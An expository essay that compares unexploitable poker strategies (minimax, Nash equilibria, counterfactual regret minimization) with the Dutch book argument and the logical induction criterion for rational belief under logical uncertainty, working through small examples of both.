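# Does success at poker support unexploitability as a standard for belief?

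## What it means to be unexploitable in poker and in belief

In game theory, a strategy is unexploitable if no opponent can profit from knowing it. A poker player could publish such a strategy in full, including how often to bluff with each hand, and opponents would gain nothing. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta announced a strategy for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, that is so close to unexploitable that a person could not detect the difference in a lifetime of play.

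A related ideal applies to beliefs. Suppose a person states a probability for every claim and will bet with anyone at the matching odds. Her beliefs are unexploitable, roughly, if no betting scheme reliably makes money from her. Since the 1920s philosophers and statisticians have used this idea to argue that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. In 2016 five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, adapted it to uncertainty about mathematics and named the resulting standard logical induction.

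Whether success at poker supports unexploitability as a standard for belief depends on how closely unexploitability in poker resembles unexploitability in belief, and so on exactly how each is defined.

### Unexploitable play

Poker players bet on who holds the best hand while keeping some of their cards hidden. Each hand of heads-up (two-player) hold'em opens with two forced bets. The larger, called the big blind, is also the unit in which players count their winnings. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (increase the bet). In the limit version, the rules fix the size of the bets and cap the number of raises. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses.

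*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) represents such a game as a tree whose branches are the possible deals and actions. Players often cannot tell where in the tree they are. In Kuhn poker, a miniature game with three cards, a player who holds the queen knows that her opponent has either the jack or the king, but not which. She therefore has to act the same way in both situations, which game theorists group into a single "information set". A strategy gives the probability of each available action at every information set. Kuhn poker has 12 of these sets, and heads-up limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10^14.

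A strategy consists of probabilities because a predictable player is easy to beat. Plus Magazine illustrates this with two players, Tom and John. If Tom always bluffs when he holds the queen, John will learn to call with the king. Tom then does better to stop bluffing. Once he stops, John's calls only lose money to Tom's ace, so John stops calling and bluffing becomes profitable again. Tom can escape the cycle only by bluffing at random, with the right frequency.

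A best response to a given strategy is a strategy that wins the most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium, and in a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria give a player the same expected winnings, which game theorists call the value of the game. The value can favour one seat, as it favours the dealer in heads-up limit hold'em.

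Exploitability is the amount by which a strategy falls short of the value when it meets its best response:

exploitability of σ = v − min u(σ, τ)

Here v is the value of the game for the player using strategy σ, u(σ, τ) is that player's average payoff against τ, and the minimum is over all strategies τ available to the opponent.

The children's game of matching pennies is small enough to work through by hand. Two players each place a coin heads up or tails up and reveal them together. If the coins match, the first player wins 1 from the second, and if they differ, the second wins 1 from the first. Because the game is symmetrical, its value is 0. Suppose the second player shows heads 60% of the time. A first player who always shows heads wins 1 in 60% of rounds and loses 1 in the other 40%, gaining an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round. Always showing tails would lose 0.2 per round, and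 any mixture of heads and tails earns something in between, so "always heads" is the best response. The biased strategy earns −0.2 per round against it, so its exploitability is 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2 per round. For a player who shows heads with probability p, the same calculation gives an exploitability of |2p − 1|, which is zero only when p is 1/2.

The even-handed player is safe but wins nothing on average from the biased one, because every strategy breaks even against a fair mixture. To win the 0.2, a player must always show heads. That strategy has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who notices the habit can show tails and win every round. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, describe the same trade-off in poker, where equilibrium strategies give up the extra money a player could win from weak opponents.

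*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) measures the trade-off between guarding against exploitation and exploiting an opponent in Leduc hold'em, a six-card game small enough for a computer to find exact best responses. One test opponent, the "maniac", raises far too often and has an exploitability of 1.26 big blinds per hand. The equilibrium strategy won only 0.018 big blinds per hand from it, while a program that adapts to its opponent won 0.839. Against a player that called somewhat too often, however, the adaptive program lost 0.165 big blinds per hand, while the equilibrium strategy roughly broke even. An unexploitable strategy therefore protects against the worst case, but other strategies can win more from a particular opponent.

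For larger games, researchers usually measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per game, written mbb/g. Conventions vary, so figures from different sources may not be directly comparable. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) averages exploitability over the two players and expresses it as a fraction of the pot, while some software adds the two players' figures together.

### Unexploitable belief

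To apply the same idea to belief, one has to turn beliefs into something an opponent can bet against. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed a way to do this in 1937, which *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) restates. He defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If her price for a ticket on rain tomorrow is 70 cents, her probability of rain is 70%.

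Suppose someone sets a price of 60 cents on each of two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both. She pays $1.20, exactly one ticket pays out, and she loses 20 cents. Bets like these, each acceptable at her stated probabilities but together certain to lose, form a Dutch book. If she had set both prices at 40 cents, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from her and made the same profit. Only prices that add up to $1 are safe. De Finetti proved more generally that a set of prices is immune to Dutch books if and only if it obeys the laws of probability. Philosophers still disagree about whether being open to a Dutch book reveals a fault in someone's beliefs or only in her betting.

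The biased player of matching pennies loses 0.2 on average but could come out ahead in any given round, while the person with incoherent prices is certain to lose 0.2.

Even so, the mathematics is closely related. In *Dutch Books and Combinatorial Games*, Harremoës (2009) proves that de Finetti's result and the existence of equilibria in two-player zero-sum games are equivalent. To see how the proof works in the rain example, suppose a bookmaker chooses which ticket to sell and an imaginary player on the bettor's side chooses the weather. The bettor gains 40 cents if the ticket pays and loses 60 cents if it does not. This is matching pennies for 50 cents a round, except that the bettor also pays 10 cents to play. In equilibrium the bookmaker sells each ticket half the time, and the bettor loses 10 cents on average whether or not it rains. If the bookmaker instead sells half of each ticket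 at once, the bettor is certain to lose 10 cents, which is a Dutch book.

If the game's value to the bettor is instead zero or more, the weather player's equilibrium mixture is a set of probabilities at which every bet on offer is fair or better. A finite collection of bets therefore either contains a Dutch book or agrees with some assignment of probabilities. Harremoës also derives the existence of equilibria from the Dutch book theorem, and concludes that the two results "refer to the same type of rationality".

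In *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, Frongillo (2025) extends the connection to long sequences of bets. Many theorems about such sequences amount to the claim that neither side gains by moving second in a zero-sum game between a Gambler and the World.

### Bets about mathematics

The Dutch book standard is too strict for anyone who needs time to think. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program is known. Someone may be unsure of its output because they have not seen the input, which they can fix by looking. They may also know everything relevant and still be unsure because the answer takes a long time to work out, as it might if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory does not allow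 for it. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" logically implies it. By the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A coherent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1+1=2, before doing any calculation.

A bookmaker who has computed the digit can make a Dutch book against anyone who has not. To be safe from every Dutch book, a reasoner would therefore have to know every logical truth, a point that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) credit to the philosopher Ellery Eells in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the theory. They respond by keeping the betting test but restricting who may bet and what counts as winning.

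A deductive process determines which bets have been settled. Each day it produces a finite list of proved sentences, and it never removes one. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every sentence that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

The market consists of the reasoner's probabilities over time, treated as prices for shares in sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at the day's prices when anyone asks.

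A trader is a betting strategy that reads the price history each day and places orders. Its orders have to change smoothly as prices change. Without that condition, a trader could take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, so no price would stop the trading. A trader is efficient if it computes its orders in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

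A trader's plausible net worth is the value of its holdings in a world that the published proofs have not yet ruled out. A trader can have several plausible net worths at once, since many of its shares concern sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues give a sample order: buy four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sell three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sell one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The order costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the deductive process has published "1+1=2", the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three shares of "1+1≠2" it sold. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes $1 on it and is 53 cents ahead overall. If the conjecture is false, the trader is $1.53 ahead. Before "1+1=2" is published, the bookkeeping also counts as possible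 a world in which "1+1=2" is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true, and in that world the trader is $6.47 behind.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a reasoner who prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents for ever, and a trader who buys one share every day. If the deductive process publishes the sentence on day t, then until that day there remains a world in which the shares are worthless, and the trader could lose what it has spent, at most t/2 dollars. From day t onwards, every remaining world makes each share worth $1, so each purchase makes a profit of 50 cents. If t is 100, the trader never has more than $50 at risk, but it is $500 ahead by day 1,000 and $5,000 ahead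 by day 10,000, and its profit grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, and placing the same simple order every day is well within the limits of efficiency. A logical inductor cannot keep its price at 50 cents like this reasoner, because its price for "1+1=2" has to approach $1.

The definition allows the reasoner to lose money. A trader that takes a million dollars from the reasoner and then makes no more has not exploited the market, because its winnings have an upper limit.

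### The argument from poker to belief

Garrabrant and colleagues present their criterion as a weakened form of the rule against Dutch books, and cite Frank Ramsey and de Finetti for support, not poker. Harremoës links games to belief through a theorem, not through any program's success at a game. Other work goes in the opposite direction, from belief to games. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle base game theory on the absence of arbitrage (a sure profit for an outsider), and call the extended rule "joint coherence". Oesterheld and Demski (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, build a theory of choice for reasoners who are not logically omniscient and then apply it to strategic interaction.

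The argument from success at poker is therefore a reconstruction, and it works by analogy. Unexploitability was once only a theoretical ideal in poker too, but it proved attainable and useful there. Since the mathematics behind it is close to the mathematics of coherent belief, one might expect the ideal to serve as well for belief. The argument rests on four claims, each of which has to hold for belief as it does for poker.

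1. Unexploitability can exist. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium, so there is always an unexploitable strategy to look for. On the side of belief, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process there is a computable logical inductor.

2. It can be reached at a usable cost. In 1997 the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. Eighteen years later the Alberta group had a near-equilibrium strategy for heads-up limit hold'em. The corresponding claim for belief is that a reasoner with realistic computing power could come close to being a logical inductor.

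3. It can be measured. A poker researcher can compute a best response and read off how much it wins. For belief there is a comparable result about finite sets of ordinary bets in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022). If no combination of bets with a largest stake of 1 yields a sure gain above ε, then the prices match the expected values under some probability distribution, apart from errors that add up to at most ε. The argument calls for a similar gauge of how far a reasoner falls short of logical induction.

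4. It is worth having. An equilibrium strategy in poker earns at least the value of the game on average, whoever sits opposite. For belief, the hope is that a reasoner whom no efficient trader can exploit will also reason well. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that if the prices failed to reflect some pattern that an efficient method can find, a trader could use the pattern to make money. They derive ten other properties that earlier writers had asked of a good reasoner, among them calibration, from computability and resistance to exploitation alone.

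The argument fails if any one of these is false of belief. If nothing could be unexploitable, unexploitability could not serve as a standard, and if only an impossibly large computer could come close, the standard would offer little guidance to actual reasoners. Without a way to measure exploitability, nobody could tell which of two imperfect reasoners was closer to meeting the standard. And if unexploitable beliefs were no more accurate or useful than others, there would be little reason to pursue them.

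Heads-up limit hold'em also has four features that belief may lack, and any of them could weaken the analogy.

Before the first card is dealt, both poker players know the deck, the legal actions and what each possible outcome pays. A reasoner betting on mathematics does not know in advance what the deductive process will output or when, and some of her bets may never be settled.

The rules of a poker game fix the set of opposing strategies. Even Leduc hold'em allows more than 10^86 strategies that involve no randomness, and a best response is the best of them all. In logical induction, the opponents are the traders that run in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues chose that limit partly for mathematical convenience, and they note that a stricter one would give "dumber" inductors that run faster.

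A poker hand ends after a few rounds of betting, and exploitability in poker is an average over hands. Exploitation by a trader is defined over an unending series of days, and no finite stretch of trading is enough to establish it.

Finally, poker's equilibria can be computed in practice. Bowling and colleagues describe methods that run in time polynomial in the size of the game's representation, and others that approach an equilibrium through repeated self-play. Garrabrant and colleagues also give an explicit algorithm for logical induction, though they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

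## Proofs about opponents: who is kept from winning, and how

Mathematicians have proved that both poker strategies and beliefs can be unexploitable, but against different opponents. An equilibrium strategy in two-player poker is safe from every opponent, even one who knows the strategy and has a far better computer. A logical inductor is safe only from traders with limited computing time, and the known algorithm achieves this by calculating what those traders would do.

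### The guarantee in poker

The guarantee in poker comes from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) quotes his later remark that there could be "no theory of games on these bases without that theorem".

A cut-down version of Tom and John's game is enough to show what the theorem does. Each player puts $1 in the pot. Tom receives an ace or a queen with equal probability, and John always holds the king. Tom can bet another $1 or give up the pot, and if he bets, John can call or fold. Tom always bets with the ace, so his only real decision is how often to bluff with the queen. His average winnings per hand are:

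| | John always calls | John always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Tom never bluffs | 50 cents | 0 |
| Tom always bluffs | 0 | $1 |

If Tom bluffs with one queen in three, he averages 33⅓ cents whether John always calls (two thirds of 50 cents) or always folds (one third of $1). Any other plan of John's is a mixture of calling and folding, so it gives Tom the same amount. If Tom bluffed more often, John could hold him below that amount by always calling, and if Tom bluffed less often, by always folding. If John calls two bets in three, Tom averages 33⅓ cents whether or not he bluffs.

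The most that Tom can guarantee himself is therefore exactly the amount to which John can hold him. The minimax theorem extends this to every finite two-player zero-sum game:

max over σ of min over τ of u(σ, τ) = min over τ of max over σ of u(σ, τ)

On the left, the first player picks a strategy σ and the opponent then picks the reply τ that minimizes the first player's payoff. On the right, the opponent picks first. Both sides equal the value of the game.

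The calculation doesn't depend on how John makes his choice. He may know that Tom bluffs with one queen in three, and he may own a supercomputer, but he can still only call or fold. More computing power helps an opponent find the best reply, but the minimum in the formula is already the result against that reply.

The same reasoning gives a way to compute the strategy. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) presents it as a linear program, an optimization problem in which every condition is a linear inequality. The unknowns are the probabilities of the player's options and a guaranteed payoff v. For each non-random strategy of the opponent, one condition requires the player to earn at least v against it, and the program makes v as large as possible. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time.

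### One trader and one price

The logical induction algorithm builds on an older idea. *Defensive forecasting* describes a game between a forecaster, a sceptic who bets against the forecasts, and reality. In each round, the sceptic first announces how much he will bet at every possible forecast. The forecaster then chooses a forecast, and reality determines the outcome. If the sceptic's bets change continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can always keep the sceptic's capital from growing, whatever the outcome.

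To see why, suppose a trader orders 10 × (0.6 − p) shares of a sentence when its price is p dollars. It buys one share at 50 cents and sells one at 70 cents. At 60 cents it does nothing, so a market that quotes 60 cents cannot lose to it. If a trader buys at every price, the market quotes $1, because a share bought at $1 can never make a profit. The market quotes zero if the trader sells at every price. Any other trader buys at some prices and sells at others, and if its orders change continuously with the price, it must order nothing at some price in between.

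*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends this result to forecasts of many quantities at once. Logical induction has to handle many sentences and infinitely many traders, with no advance information about which traders are any good.

### The logical induction algorithm

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues has three parts. Budgeter limits what each trader can lose, TradingFirm merges the traders into one, and MarketMaker finds prices at which the merged trader gains almost nothing.

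Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and scales down any order that could lose more than the trader has left. Suppose b is 5 and the trader has bought six shares of a sentence A at 50 cents each. In a world where A is false, the trader has lost $3 and has $2 left. It then orders eight shares of a sentence B at 50 cents each, which could lose another $4, so Budgeter halves the order to four shares. If the deductive process had already published A, the six shares would be worth $6 in every remaining world, so the trader would have $8 available and the whole order would go through.

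Budgeter also tracks what the trader would have lost at full size. The full order for B would have put $7 at risk. If the budget is $5, that exceeds it, so Budgeter cancels all of this trader's orders from the next day on. If the budget is $8, the trader can keep trading. By definition, a trader that exploits the market never loses more than some fixed amount, so a large enough budget will never interfere with it.

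TradingFirm needs a list of all the efficient traders, but no general test can determine whether a program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by pairing every program with every polynomial. If a program fails to produce a valid order within the number of steps its polynomial allows, it places no order that day. The resulting list contains only efficient traders and includes each at least once. Trader number k joins on day k, so only finitely many are active at any time.

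TradingFirm then adds up the orders, giving trader k on a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). Trader 3 on a $5 budget has a weight of 2^(−8), or 1/256. Each trader has infinitely many copies, one for every whole-number budget. But on any given day, budgets above a certain size don't change the trader's orders, so a computer can still calculate the total. If every trader lost its whole budget, the merged trader would lose the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2.

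MarketMaker receives the merged trader's rule, which specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at every possible combination of prices. Finding safe prices is harder than with a single sentence, because the order for one sentence can depend on the price of another. For example, a trader might order 1 − p − q shares each of "the digit is odd", priced at p, and "the digit is even", priced at q. Without estimating whether the digit is odd or even, it buys both when the prices sum to less than 1 and sells both when they sum to more than 1.

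Garrabrant and colleagues look for safe prices by raising the price of whatever the trader buys and lowering the price of whatever it sells. Their rule adds the number of shares ordered to the price and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that any continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one combination of prices unchanged. At such a fixed point, the trader either orders nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, and none of these can make money in any world. In the example, the fixed points are all the pairs of prices that add up to $1.

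The theorem proves that a fixed point exists but gives no method for reaching it. For example, if both prices start at 40 cents, the trader orders 0.2 shares of each and the rule raises both prices to 60 cents. The trader then sells 0.2 shares of each, and both prices return to 40 cents. If the adjustment were repeated, the prices would alternate between 40 and 60 cents forever.

MarketMaker therefore searches through all possible lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the merged trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. If the trader's order mentions m sentences, MarketMaker has to check at most 2^m combinations of true and false for each list. The search always ends, because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, so prices close enough to a fixed point are nearly as safe as the fixed point itself. Since the daily limits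 of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to $1, the merged trader can never make more than that in total.

The proof that no efficient trader exploits the market is now short. Suppose trader 3 could make unlimited money on a $5 budget. The merged trader would receive 1/256 of those winnings and lose at most $2 through the other traders, so it would make unlimited money too. But it can never make more than $1, so trader 3's winnings on this budget must be less than 256 × $3, or $768. The same calculation gives trader 1,000 a limit that is more than 300 digits long. This satisfies the definition of a logical inductor, which requires only that the limit be finite, but it doesn't show how soon the guarantee becomes useful.

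Proofs affect the prices only through Budgeter, which uses them to calculate how much each trader has left. A simplified market with two traders shows how this improves the prices. The first trader has a weight of 1/2 and orders 0.4 − p shares of each new sentence, where p is the price in dollars. The second has a weight of 1/4 and orders 0.8 − p shares. The market sets the price at 53⅓ cents, where their weighted orders cancel. The first trader then sells what the second buys, and the market itself has nothing at stake. If such sentences keep turning out to be true, the first trader loses money to the second until Budgeter shuts it out, and the price rises to 80 cents.

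### Opponents known in advance and opponents still to come

The rules of poker fix the set of strategies an opponent can use, so a player can prepare for all of them at once. *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis* (2024) describes the strategies in von Neumann's theorem as points in a closed and bounded region of finite-dimensional space. John's strategy in the small game is a single number, the probability that he calls. In hold'em the region has an enormous but finite number of dimensions, and a strategy that is safe against every strategy in it is safe from the first hand.

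The logical induction algorithm works through an infinite list of efficient traders, adding them one at a time to those it guards against. On day 999 it does not yet account for trader 1,000, which may have been winning since the first day. The definition allows this because a trader can win only a finite amount in a finite number of days. But on any given day, the algorithm guards against only finitely many of the traders it must eventually resist.

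A trader outside the list can win without limit. Suppose that on each day n the market prices the sentence "the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7". If no efficient method can predict these digits, even using the market's prices, the price approaches 10 cents, since about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader with exponentially more time can calculate each digit and buy only the true sentences. If it buys one share at a time and waits for the deductive process to publish that sentence before buying another, it makes about 90 cents each time and never has much more than 10 cents at risk.

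Poker has no counterpart to this trader. Once somebody has worked out an equilibrium strategy, a slow computer can play it and remain safe from even the fastest computer. This makes the first of the four claims weaker for belief than for poker. Beliefs can be unexploitable, but only relative to a chosen set of opponents, and someone with enough computing power may still be able to take as much money as they like.

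### The order of moves

A poker player can commit to an equilibrium strategy first and let the opponent respond. Conitzer notes that in two-player zero-sum games, the best strategies to commit to publicly are exactly the equilibrium strategies, so the player loses nothing by going first. This is a special property of zero-sum games. In another game he analyses, a player who gets a payoff of 1 when both sides choose at the same time can get almost 2.5 by committing to the right mixed strategy in advance.

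MarketMaker has to go second because the safe prices depend on the merged trader's rule. In *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, Svozil (2026) shows how strong the advantage of going second can be in an ordinary financial market. For any trading program that always returns an exact position, he constructs a sequence of prices on which it never makes a profit, by running the program and moving the price against its position. If a trader holds one share in the first period, bets on a fall with one share in the second and then stops, the prices go from 100 to 90, then to 99 and 108.9. The trader loses 10 in the first period and 9 in the second.

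The construction also works in reverse. If a known program generates the prices and they change in every period, a trader can run the program, calculate the next change and profit every time. Svozil points out that the two sides cannot both respond last, even if each has the other's code.

MarketMaker has a harder task than Svozil's market, which can move prices freely. A share in a proved sentence is worth $1 whatever price the market quoted, so MarketMaker has to find prices that are safe whether the sentence is true or false.

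The algorithm goes second, but its guarantee does not depend on a real bettor revealing her method before she asks for odds. If her method is efficient, it is already on TradingFirm's list, so the algorithm can calculate her orders without being given the method. The difficulty is the amount of computation, because the logical induction algorithm has to run a growing collection of opponents every day, while a poker player can solve one game and reuse the strategy against everyone.

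The market's code can also be public. The code and the deductive process together determine every price, and anyone may study the program and design a trader to beat it. But an efficient trader cannot run the program fast enough to profit as Svozil's trader does. The market is therefore protected by its opponents' lack of time, whereas an equilibrium strategy in poker is protected even against opponents with unlimited time.

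### Randomness and continuity

Publishing a poker strategy is safe only if the outcomes of its random choices stay secret. In matching pennies, a player loses every round if her opponent sees her coin before choosing his.

Logical induction needs no such secrecy. Traders can see and respond to the market's exact prices because their trades have to meet the continuity requirement, a restriction that poker players do not face.

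A trader could break the restriction by buying one share of a sentence at any price below 50 cents and selling one share at any price of 50 cents or more. If the market quotes 49.9 cents, the trader gains 50.1 cents if the sentence is true. If the market quotes 50 cents, the trader gains 50 cents if it is false. Whatever price MarketMaker sets, the trader wins in some world. The restriction rules out this sudden jump from buying to selling. A trader may still switch from buying a share at 49.9 cents to selling one at 50.1 cents, as long as its orders pass through zero on the way. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how precisely a trader can read the prices.

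Randomness would also solve the problem. Suppose the market tosses a coin to decide between quoting 49.9 cents and 50 cents. If the sentence is true, the trader gains 50.1 cents half the time and loses 50 cents half the time, for an average gain of 0.05 cents. If the sentence is false, the average is the same. The market can make the average as small as it likes by choosing two prices closer together. This works only if the truth of the sentence does not depend on the coin, but it can when the sentence is about the market's own prices.

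Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, find the same choice between randomness and continuity in weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. Suppose it rains exactly when her forecast is below 50%. Then no method that chooses forecasts without randomness can be calibrated. A method that picks its forecast at random can be calibrated whatever the weather, as long as the weather does not depend on the number it actually picks. The proof uses the minimax theorem.

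Foster and Hart also define a less strict standard, continuous calibration, which groups together days with similar forecasts instead of treating 69.9% and 70% as unrelated. A forecaster can meet this standard without randomness, even if the weather responds to her forecast. Here the proof uses Brouwer's theorem. Foster and Hart compare the difference between the two standards to the difference between random and non-random strategies in a zero-sum game, where an optimal random strategy stops being optimal if the opponent learns the selected move.

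They also note that the fixed-point method is harder to carry out, since it requires finding a fixed point in every period instead of solving a small zero-sum game. The logical induction algorithm has a similar drawback, because it uses brute-force search where a linear program would find an equilibrium in a game of the same size.

The idea of unexploitable belief does not require continuity, because randomization can be used instead. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) covers both approaches in a single framework. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest a randomized version, in which traders never see the prices and can only sample answers. If the market's probability for a sentence is 30%, a trader who asks about it gets the answer "true" 30% of the time.

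### Why poker's guarantee needs two players

With three players, an equilibrium strategy may no longer be safe. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat each show heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays $1 to each of the others. One equilibrium is for everyone to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Each player then breaks even on average, and nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

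Now suppose that Bob and Cat both show heads every time, while Ann continues to choose at random. Half the time she matches them and nothing happens. The other half she is the odd one out and pays $2, so she loses an average of $1 per round, even though she is playing an equilibrium strategy in a symmetrical, zero-sum game. No other strategy would give her a better guarantee, because if she favours one side of the coin, Bob and Cat can both show the other.

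The game also has an equilibrium in which everyone always shows heads and another in which everyone always shows tails. If Ann follows the first and the other two follow the second, she loses $2 every round, although all three are playing equilibrium strategies. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) warns that in games with more than two players, strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together.

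Real card games have the same difficulty. In guts poker, players decide simultaneously whether to stay in or drop out. *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021) shows that with three players, no strategy guarantees that the first player will at least break even on average, even though the game has a symmetric equilibrium in which everyone does break even. The first player has such a guarantee if the other two must use identical strategies, but not if their strategies can differ. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) finds several equilibria in a game with only four cards.

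*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) explains that any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who makes no decisions and whose payoff cancels the sum of the other two. Three-player zero-sum games therefore include all the complications of two-player games in which the players' interests partly coincide. According to Conitzer, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding an equilibrium in those games either. Pluribus plays six-player poker without the guarantee that protects a two-player equilibrium strategy.

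A logical inductor faces infinitely many traders, but all this counts less against the analogy than it might seem to, because the traders deal only with the market. The reasoner loses whatever they win as a group, however they divide it. TradingFirm can therefore combine them into a single opponent, which leaves a two-player zero-sum game.

Ann could also treat Bob and Cat as one opponent, but that would guarantee only that her expected loss is at most $1 per round. Merging the traders weakens the reasoner's guarantee much less. The merged trader's orders are still continuous, so there are prices at which it gains nothing, even if some of the traders are working together. The rules of the game let Bob and Cat force Ann into a bad bet by coordinating, but traders cannot force one on the market because the market chooses the prices.

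### How arbitrary is polynomial time?

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly for convenience. They write that their method would work just as well with traders limited to linear time, where the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of days.

The choice matters less than one might expect. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that a market that resists polynomial-time traders also contains one that resists exponential-time traders. The second market consists of the first market's prices on days 2^(2^n) (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), with the list of published proofs thinned out in the same way.

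The proof turns a trader that exploits the thinned-out market into one that exploits the original. Suppose the first trader takes exponential time, for example 2^(n^3) steps to place its nth order. In the original market, that order falls on day 2^(2^n). The day number grows much faster than the first trader's workload, so by then a polynomial-time trader is allowed more than enough steps to compute the same order. This second trader places the same orders on those days and does nothing on the others. If the first trader could make unlimited money from the thinned-out market, the second could do the same in the original, which is impossible.

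Here, "polynomial time" limits how much computing a trader can do by a given date, so counting the dates differently changes the limit. Protection against more powerful traders requires waiting longer for prices. For example, the fifth set of prices in the thinned-out market comes from day 4,294,967,296 of the original.

The result does not work in the other direction. A market could have excellent prices on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, and absurd ones on every other day. If trading took place only on the days with excellent prices, the market might resist even exponential-time traders, but a simple trader could exploit it if trading took place every day. However, a market that resists a powerful class of traders also resists any weaker class that trades on the same days.

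A market whose prices a computer can calculate cannot resist every trader that a computer could run, so belief cannot have the complete protection that poker has. Given enough time, a trader could run the market's own program, work out the day's prices in advance and write fixed orders based on them. Fixed orders do not change with the price, so they satisfy the continuity requirement, and the trader could keep winning bets on sentences about the market's own prices indefinitely. Such a market may still resist polynomial-time traders, exponential-time traders or some more powerful class.

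## Proofs about time: finite bounds and limits

An equilibrium strategy protects a poker player from the first hand, but someone must compute it beforehand. For the usual method, a formula gives a number of rounds of computation that is enough to reach a given accuracy. The definition of a logical inductor includes no such bound, and no computer could calculate one that covered every theorem of arithmetic. However, the logical induction algorithm limits how much each trader can win, and forecasters who face a fixed set of tests have guarantees much like the one in poker.

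### How quickly self-play approaches an equilibrium

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is a popular alternative to linear programming for large games. It plays two strategies against each other repeatedly and adjusts both in response to regret. A player's regret for an action is how much more she would have earned so far by taking that action every time. Under a rule called regret matching, she chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret.

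Tom and John can learn their small game in this way. Tom starts by bluffing with half his queens, and John starts by calling half the time. Against John's mixture, Tom would have averaged 50 cents by always bluffing and 25 cents by never bluffing. His own mixture averaged 37.5 cents, so his regret is 12.5 cents for bluffing and −12.5 cents for not bluffing. John would have lost less by always calling. In round 2, Tom therefore bluffs every time and John calls every time. Tom averages zero, 50 cents less than he would have made by never bluffing, so his regret for not bluffing rises to 37.5 cents. In round 3 he bluffs with one queen in four, because bluffing accounts for 12.5 of his 50 cents of regret. Both strategies keep changing, but their averages over all rounds approach the equilibrium, in which Tom bluffs with one queen in three and John calls two bets in three.

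Tammelin, Burch and colleagues show how fast this happens in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*. If there are |A| actions and their payoffs lie within a range of width L, a player's total regret after T rounds is at most L√(|A|T), whatever the opponent does, so her average regret per round is at most L√|A|/√T. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning their average strategy. In Tom and John's game, L is $1 and |A| is 2. After 80,000 rounds, each player's average regret is at most half a cent, so neither could gain more than 1 cent per hand by changing strategy. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

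Hold'em has far too many complete strategies for a computer to store a regret for each, so CFR stores a regret for each action at every information set. It values an action as if the player had tried to reach that point in the game, weighted by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead there. Her regret for the whole game is at most the sum of these regrets, so CFR can keep it small by keeping each of them small.

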